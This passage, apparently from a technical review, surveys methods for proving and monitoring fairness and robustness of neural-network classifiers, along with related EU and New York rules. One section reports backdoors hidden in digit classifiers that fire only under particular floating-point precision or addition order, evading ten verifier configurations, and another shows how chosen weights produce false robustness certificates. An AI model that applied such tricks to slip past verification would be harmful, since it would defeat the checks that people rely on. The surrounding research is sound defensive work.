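A stronger penalty can reduce accuracy. For German Credit, increasing its weight fivefold raised the certified share from 95% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 66.3%. About 70% of the people in this dataset are good risks, so approving everyone would be more accurate than using the model trained with the stronger penalty.

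Khedr and Shoukry also tried a local penalty, which covers only the neighbourhoods of training examples. It was less effective on German Credit and Adult but more effective on Law School, where it raised the certified share to 86.5% with identical features and 78.5% with a tolerance.

The two versions of CertiFair failed to certify 4.94% and 13.59% of partitions on German Credit. Fu and colleagues mistakenly cite these figures as the percentages of randomly sampled pairs that still show violations. The figures cannot be compared with REGLO's violation rate, which does count sampled pairs.

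### Fairness through random sensitive features

Training a network without the sensitive feature is the simplest way to guarantee that it has no causal discrimination on any input. Khedr and Shoukry object that other features can reveal gender or ethnicity, so discrimination may continue. They are right, but a proof that changing gender alone never changes the decision does not rule out such discrimination either. A network trained without the feature is therefore the natural benchmark for the methods that follow.

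*Correct-By-Construction* keeps the sensitive feature but randomises it during training, starting from a network that Fairify has proved fair. Each training step randomly replaces some people's sensitive values, with a probability chosen to make the expected effect on certain weights zero. With two genders, for example, a coin toss might decide each person's recorded gender. The recorded gender then carries no information about the correct answer, so on average training does not push the network to use it.

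The paper claims a global guarantee that its proof does not establish. The theorem about a training step shows only that the updated network is "expected to be individually fair". Each step uses a limited number of people with randomly assigned genders, so the numbers of men and women typically differ, by about eight in a batch of 64. Gender can therefore correlate with the correct answers by chance, and this correlation can change the weights. The proof also approximates the effect of each step as linear, and the small errors could add up over thousands of steps.

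Verifying the trained networks would resolve the doubt, but the paper reports verification only for the six initial networks. It tests the trained ones by changing each test person's sensitive feature, which changed no decisions on any of six datasets. The German Credit test set has 200 people, so by the rule of three, the violation rate there could still be as high as 1.5%.

It works well as an empirical method. Across nine combinations of dataset and sensitive feature, its average accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 80.8% for ordinary training. Accuracy fell most on COMPAS, from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training on Adult took only 2% longer than usual.

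### Repairing fairness around 100 people

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, offer a firm guarantee for a smaller set of inputs. Their tool, ProF, repairs a biased network using 100 people from its training data. It guarantees that the repaired network gives each of these people the same decision as anyone who differs from them only in sensitive features. If gender is the sensitive feature and takes two values, the guarantee covers 100 pairs of people.

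ProF first adjusts all layers except the last so that they produce similar values for similar people. It measures the remaining differences with interval bounds, which cover every permitted combination of features. It then uses a mixed-integer solver to find the smallest change to the last layer that puts each group of similar people entirely on one side of the decision boundary.

The second step uses symbolic bounds, which express the hidden values as linear functions of the inputs. With plain intervals, the solver would also have to change the weights to account for combinations of hidden values that cannot occur. Both methods are sound, but symbolic bounds never require a larger change to the weights than intervals do.

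Ma and colleagues tested ProF on networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies, in nine combinations of dataset and sensitive feature. Before repair, an average of 9% of the 100 chosen people could get a different decision if their sensitive features changed, and after repair none could. The repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

The repair also reduced discrimination for people other than those chosen, but without a guarantee. In samples of 100,000 random inputs, the average share with discrimination fell from 4.8% to 0.33%, though it was still 1.3% for the Bank network. Four testing tools that search for discrimination also found 84% to 95% fewer cases after repair.

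ProF can also allow small differences in a non-sensitive feature. With a tolerance of one working hour per week on Adult, for example, it again removed all violations around the chosen people. Across all such tests, the share of random inputs with discrimination fell from 7.7% to 0.6%.

After repair, neither gender nor age caused any discrimination in the German Credit samples, but the two repaired networks may have achieved this simply by approving everyone. Both had an accuracy of exactly 69.67%, close to the 70% of people in the dataset who are good risks. Reporting the share of approvals, as Khedr and Shoukry do, would show whether this happened.

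### Networks made of logic gates

A more radical approach is to replace the neurons with logic gates. Each gate in a logic-gate network takes two true-or-false values and returns one, such as whether both are true or whether exactly one is. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu et al., 2025) shows how to verify the global robustness and fairness of these networks.

A gate with two inputs can compute one of 16 possible functions. The connections between gates are random and fixed, so training only chooses each gate's function. During training, every gate computes a weighted mixture of all 16 functions, so the usual gradient methods work. Afterwards, each gate keeps a single function. Each class has its own group of output gates, and the model predicts the class with the most true outputs. The confidence is that class's share of all true outputs.

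Numerical features must also become true-or-false values. For incomes up to 10,000 dollars in steps of 500, the network would receive the answers to questions such as "is income above 500?" and "is income above 1,000?". Raising the income by one step changes one answer. Two incomes in the same step give the network identical inputs, so a proof for all combinations of steps also covers all real-valued incomes. However, 499 and 501 dollars count as one step apart, just like 1 and 999.

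A SAT solver, which decides whether a formula of true-or-false variables has a solution, can check such a network directly. Like Athavale and colleagues in 2024, Kresse and colleagues encode two copies of the network together with the negated one-sided confidence property. Their encoding needs no softmax approximation, so the method is sound and complete over the whole domain.

Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five datasets, with at most 20 steps for each numerical feature. On Adult, the larger networks were about 83% accurate, compared with 77% for Athavale and colleagues' network, though the two studies may have prepared the data differently. Kresse and colleagues do not compare running times because they could not reproduce the earlier ones, and sometimes needed minutes where Athavale and colleagues had reported less than one.

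For a COMPAS network with 300 gates per layer and a German Credit network with 50, every fairness query took less than ten seconds. Age did not affect the German Credit network's decision at any confidence. For gender and ethnicity, Kresse and colleagues searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which each network is fair, with a limit of eight hours. On German Credit, the search ran out of time for most networks with more than 100 gates per layer. It succeeded for all networks on the other four datasets, including a version of Adult with five income classes.

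The difference probably reflects the number of possible inputs as well as the number of gates. In this study, Adult has three numerical features, with at most 8,000 combinations of steps for each combination of categories. German Credit has 12 categorical features and four numerical ones with five steps each. Even if each categorical feature had only three values, there would be 332 million combinations.

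The size of the output layer determines how finely the network can measure confidence. On the Adult dataset, enlarging the earlier layers while keeping 150 output gates added little to the solving time. Enlarging the output layer to 300 gates made solving much slower but raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.4%.

Kresse and colleagues checked whether any input reaches the thresholds they found, which Athavale and colleagues did not do in 2024. Such inputs always existed for fairness, but for robustness on the two-class Adult data, none existed when numerical features could differ by four or five steps, so those proofs cover no decisions.

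## What a proof leaves open about the deployed system

A verifier proves a property of a mathematical function on a stated set of inputs. The proof may not apply to the program a bank runs, because of the program's arithmetic on particular hardware, the inputs it receives from other programs, or the steps before and after the model runs, including how people use its output. Even if the proof does apply, the property may be weaker than what people mean by fairness.

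### Arithmetic on paper and on a computer

Most verifiers assume that a network computes with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. Computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right therefore gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1.

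Every neuron adds up many numbers, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and even how many inputs the computer processes at once. Because the computer rounds as it adds, the order can change the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this by hiding backdoors in a network for handwritten digits. These backdoors respond to the computer's arithmetic, not to a special input. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another was 98.11% accurate on a graphics processor that received ten images at a time, but got almost every image wrong when it received them one by one.

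Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on these networks. None reliably detected the backdoor that depends on precision. All ten also missed the hardest of the three backdoors that depend on the order of addition, although none of the eight environments tested triggered it. Exact arithmetic would not help, because the verifier would still analyse the network as mathematically defined, not as deployed.

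### A certifier with its own proof

Verifiers are programs, so they can contain errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the software that Leino and colleagues had released for their globally robust networks and found two bugs and a rounding problem.

One bug made the software underestimate Lipschitz constants when a layer's weights were small. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer in an ordinary digit-classification network and doubled those of the next, which leaves the true constant essentially unchanged. The software then reported that the network classified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly and robustly at a distance of 1.58. An attack found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified. The other bug made the software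 certify an input as robust at any distance if all classes had equal scores.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier, and proved that it certifies only robust outputs. It calculates with exact fractions and approaches each layer's norm from above, so it cannot underestimate the Lipschitz constant. On a digit network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test images at a distance of 0.3, almost as many as the old software's 95.76%. But calculating with exact fractions is slow, and computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10.

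The proof covers the certifier's arithmetic but assumes that the network computes with real numbers. Murray tested whether this assumption matters in practice by searching for false certificates on networks that compute with ordinary 32-bit rounding. The search found some, but only for distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the distances used in the original tests, it found none for any certified test image.

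The result was different when an attacker could choose the weights, as in the digit network with altered biases from the previous section. Its last hidden layer adds a million to every value, and the output layer subtracts the effect. The two steps nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but on a computer they leave large rounding errors. For 24 of the 9,549 certified images, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classifies differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network led to 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. The images that disprove the certificates for both networks have ordinary 8-bit pixel values, so accepting only real image files would not exclude them.

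### Certificates that allow for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem. The change in output that it allows approaches zero as two inputs get closer, whereas rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close they are. Murray therefore adds a separate term. If the winning class leads a rival by a margin *m*, the certifier requires

m > L·ε + E,

where *E* bounds the effect of rounding on the margin, both at the input itself and at every other input within ε. It also checks that no intermediate value becomes too large for the number format. The table shows the share of test inputs certified for 32-bit networks. In the last column, the certifier tightens *E* with measurements from a 64-bit run of the network. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset.

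| Network | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| HIGGS | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 occurs because its inputs are large compared with the certified distance. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, so they take up more of the margin. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since a network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only 1.2 points.

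The method computes the norms for the CIFAR-10 network in about 20 seconds instead of 19 hours, then needs 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. However, it certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the Python program that applies it, and the theory does not cover hardware that merges several operations into one.

These certificates cover single inputs, but the fairness proofs that Athavale and colleagues obtained with Marabou have the same weakness. Murray lists Marabou and α,β-CROWN among the tools that assume real arithmetic throughout. For bound-based verifiers, Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order of operations in the deployed system and making the verifier follow it. Another option is to use a model that does almost no rounding. A random forest that counts votes only compares numbers and tallies the votes, so rounding can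 affect it only when its inputs are converted to the computer's format. Boosted trees are more exposed to rounding because they add decimal values.

### Applicants who cannot exist

Suppose a hiring model reads an applicant's age, from 18 to 70, and years of work experience, from 0 to 50. The box formed by these ranges includes an 18-year-old with 30 years of experience. If nobody starts work before age 16, experience cannot exceed age minus 16, and 44% of the box describes impossible people. A verifier that searches the whole box may report a violation that could never affect anyone.

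The simplest remedy is to give the verifier the rule. In a solver, "experience ≤ age − 16" is one more linear constraint. For a tree ensemble, a program can check the corner of each violating box where age is highest and experience lowest. Suppose a model discriminates only among people aged up to 25 with more than 10 years of experience. The corner is then age 25 with 10 years of experience. The rule allows at most nine years at that age, so the whole box is impossible and the violation can be ignored.

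The resulting proof covers only inputs that obey the rule. If an applicant types 30 years instead of 3, the proof doesn't cover that input, and the model's decision may depend on gender. An attacker can submit such inputs on purpose. The bank can close this gap by checking each application against the rule before running the model, and sending any that break it to a member of staff. The proof then covers every decision the model makes.

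Rules learned from data remove more unrealistic inputs but are riskier. Varshney and colleagues, for example, can steer their search towards pairs that resemble the training data. This helps them find realistic violations, but a proof that leaves out all unusual-looking inputs doesn't cover unusual people. A rule that accepts 99% of past applicants could exclude every member of a minority that makes up 0.5% of them.

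Realism is hardest to define when the verifier changes the sensitive feature. In the Adult dataset, the "relationship" feature has separate values for husbands and wives. Changing only a husband's sex produces a female husband, which is a contradiction under the dataset's categories. If both people in a pair must be realistic, the verifier can't compare him with anyone. A model could then reject every wife and accept every husband without violating the property. To compare husbands with wives, the user has to list both sex and relationship as sensitive so that they can change together.

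### Discrimination without the sensitive feature

A model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity passes the causal discrimination check but can still discriminate through correlated features. Suppose a bank's classifier reads only the applicant's district, approving everyone from the North and rejecting everyone from the South. In the table, 90% of the applicants in each group and district would repay a loan.

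| District | Decision | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | approved | 800 | 720 | 200 | 180 |
| South | rejected | 200 | 180 | 800 | 720 |

The classifier approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, both overall and among people who would repay, so differences in risk do not justify the gap. A model could learn such a rule from the decisions of loan officers who avoided the South.

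Discrimination through other features also happens in practice. Calzavara and colleagues mention an algorithm used in the United States that wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than other patients with similar conditions. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but it predicted the cost of care, which was lower for Black patients because they received less care when equally ill.

A remedy for unequal approval rates can also make a classifier fail the check. If the bank added points to group B's scores to offset the effect of the district, the approval rates would move closer together, but the classifier would now fail because its decisions would depend on ethnicity.

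### Similarity metrics and causal models

One reply is to choose a better similarity metric. In the framework of Dwork and colleagues, the bank or a regulator could set the distance between two people to zero if they have equal ability to repay, wherever they live. The district classifier violates that condition. Existing verifiers can check a simple version of the condition by treating the district as a sensitive feature, but someone must decide which features to treat this way. Income is often correlated with ethnicity too, and a bank that had to ignore every correlated feature would have little left to base its decisions on.

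The other reply uses a causal model, a set of equations that describe how a person's features arise. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group and everything affected by group membership had changed too. In the example, changing someone's ethnicity may also change where they live.

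Suppose a number *u*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, represents everything besides group membership that affects where a person lives. In one causal model, members of group A live in the North if *u* is below 0.8, and members of group B do if *u* is below 0.2. Anyone with *u* between 0.2 and 0.8 would live in a different district if they belonged to the other group. The classifier therefore treats 60% of people unfairly in this sense, although its causal discrimination score is zero. A solver could find these people by joining two copies of the classifier and adding the equations that determine each copy's district.

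The answer depends on the equations. In a second model, members of group B live in the North if *u* is *above* 0.8. This model produces the same table, but everyone would live in the other district if they changed groups, so the classifier treats 100% of people unfairly. Data on who lives where cannot show which model is correct. A proof of counterfactual fairness therefore depends on causal assumptions, much as a proof of group fairness depends on a population model. Some philosophers also doubt that it makes sense to ask what a particular person would have been like with a different ethnicity.

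### Before and after the model

A verified model is usually one step in a longer process. For example, the corrected loan classifier from the first section approves incomes above 4,000 dollars and does not discriminate by gender. But if an applicant leaves the income field blank, the bank's software might fill in the average for their gender, say 4,200 dollars for men and 3,800 for women. A man with savings below 20,000 dollars would then get the loan, and an otherwise identical woman would not. The whole system is therefore unfair even though the model still meets the proved definition of fairness. The remedy is to verify the preprocessing together with the model, which is often feasible because filling in blanks, rescaling and grouping values are simple operations.

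Decision thresholds cause a similar problem. Suppose a man scores 0.65 and an otherwise identical woman scores 0.55. If the bank approves scores above 0.5, both get the loan, which is consistent with a proof that gender never changes the decision. If the bank later raises the cutoff to 0.6, only the man gets it. A proof that gender never changes the *score* would hold at any cutoff, but that property is much harder to satisfy for a model that uses gender.

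A proof about the model also does not cover the decisions of the people who use it. Loan officers may overrule the model's rejections more often for men than for women. To detect this, the bank has to compare final decisions, not just the model's recommendations.

Finally, a proof applies to one set of weights. Retraining the network or compressing it to save memory produces a different function. The bank can rerun the verifier before every release, but the result may change, as it did between Le and Cao's random seeds.

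### Monitoring decisions as they are made

Clemont, a monitor by Gupta and colleagues, complements proofs by checking the deployed system itself. It stores every past input with its output. When it raises an alarm, it returns all the earlier inputs that conflict with the new decision, so that a person can investigate. Because it needs only inputs and outputs, it could equally well monitor the final decisions of a bank's staff.

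The most time-consuming step is the search for similar inputs, known as the fixed-radius nearest neighbour problem. Comparing each new input with all earlier ones takes longer as the history grows. Faster methods arrange the history in an index, but rebuilding the index after every decision would be slow. Clemont therefore keeps recent inputs in a short list, which it searches one by one, and periodically moves them into the index.

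A second method divides each numerical feature into intervals as wide as the permitted difference. With a tolerance of 100 dollars, incomes of 3,950 and 4,020 fall into neighbouring intervals and count as similar. Incomes of 3,910 and 4,090 also fall into neighbouring intervals but are 180 dollars apart, so the tool compares the exact values before raising an alarm. Inputs more than one interval apart need no comparison. If similarity depends on the largest difference in any feature, several processors can each search some of the features, and Clemont keeps only the inputs that all of them return.

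On German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, the monitors needed at most about 5 milliseconds per decision and 360 MB of memory. On ImageNet photographs, which have about 150,000 values each, one index-based monitor took 38 seconds per image on a single thread and 0.6 seconds on 16 threads, with 65 GB of memory. The simplest method, which compares each input with all earlier ones, was the fastest on these benchmarks because their histories were short. Gupta and colleagues also ran the monitors on a sequence of 10.5 million decisions.

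The monitors found violations in every robustness test and in most fairness tests. Models trained to be robust or fair had fewer violations, but many still had some.

A monitor can detect a violation only after both members of a pair have appeared. In the original loan classifier, one applicant in 5,000 falls into the group where gender matters. After 100,000 decisions, about 20 such people have applied, perhaps ten men and ten women, which makes 100 mixed pairs. If their incomes and savings are spread evenly over the affected range, the chance that a given pair is within 100 dollars in income and 1,000 dollars in savings is about 0.12%, so the expected number of detectable pairs is 0.12. After a million decisions, the expected number rises to 12 because there are 100 times as many pairs.

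The tolerance also produces alarms unrelated to discrimination, which someone has to separate from those that point to it. For example, two applicants with low savings who earn 3,990 and 4,010 dollars trigger an alarm because their incomes fall on either side of the cutoff.

A bank that can run its own model can check for strict causal discrimination more simply, by running each application a second time with the gender changed, as Themis does with random inputs. This check needs no history or tolerance, and it uses the deployed arithmetic. It catches such discrimination in every application the bank receives, as long as the sensitive feature has few possible values and the model always gives the same answer for the same input. Unlike a global proof, it can't show before deployment that no such discrimination will occur.

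### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. These requirements apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

*Article 15* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers must address adversarial examples where appropriate. Systems that continue to learn after deployment need safeguards against biased outputs that feed back into later inputs. The article sets no numerical limit for robustness and does not require a proof. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence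 Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires providers to test systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Measuring how often a model violates a property fits this wording better than determining only whether the property holds. A complete proof of robustness could be strong evidence that a model meets such a threshold, since it rules out violations on the whole domain. Providers would still need to run the tests, which must also show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose.

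For fairness, the European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires providers to examine their datasets for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. These obligations concern the data, so a proof about the trained model does not meet them. EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The district classifier could fall under this prohibition even though it passes the causal discrimination check.

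The bank needs to know its applicants' ethnicity, at least for a sample, to discover that problem. *Article 4a* of the Act allows providers to process such sensitive data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A proof that a model ignores ethnicity has the practical advantage of needing no personal data, but it cannot reveal that problem.

Technical standards could eventually give proofs a clearer role, because under the Act, systems that conform to its official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament timeline, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the others were still in development.

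New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is more specific. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the district classifier screened job applicants, the result for group B would be 20% divided by 80%, or 0.25.

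The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so the employer could publish a figure of 0.25 and still meet the audit requirement, though other laws against discrimination would still apply. A proof that ethnicity never affects the decision could not replace the audit, because the auditor must calculate the rates from data about people.
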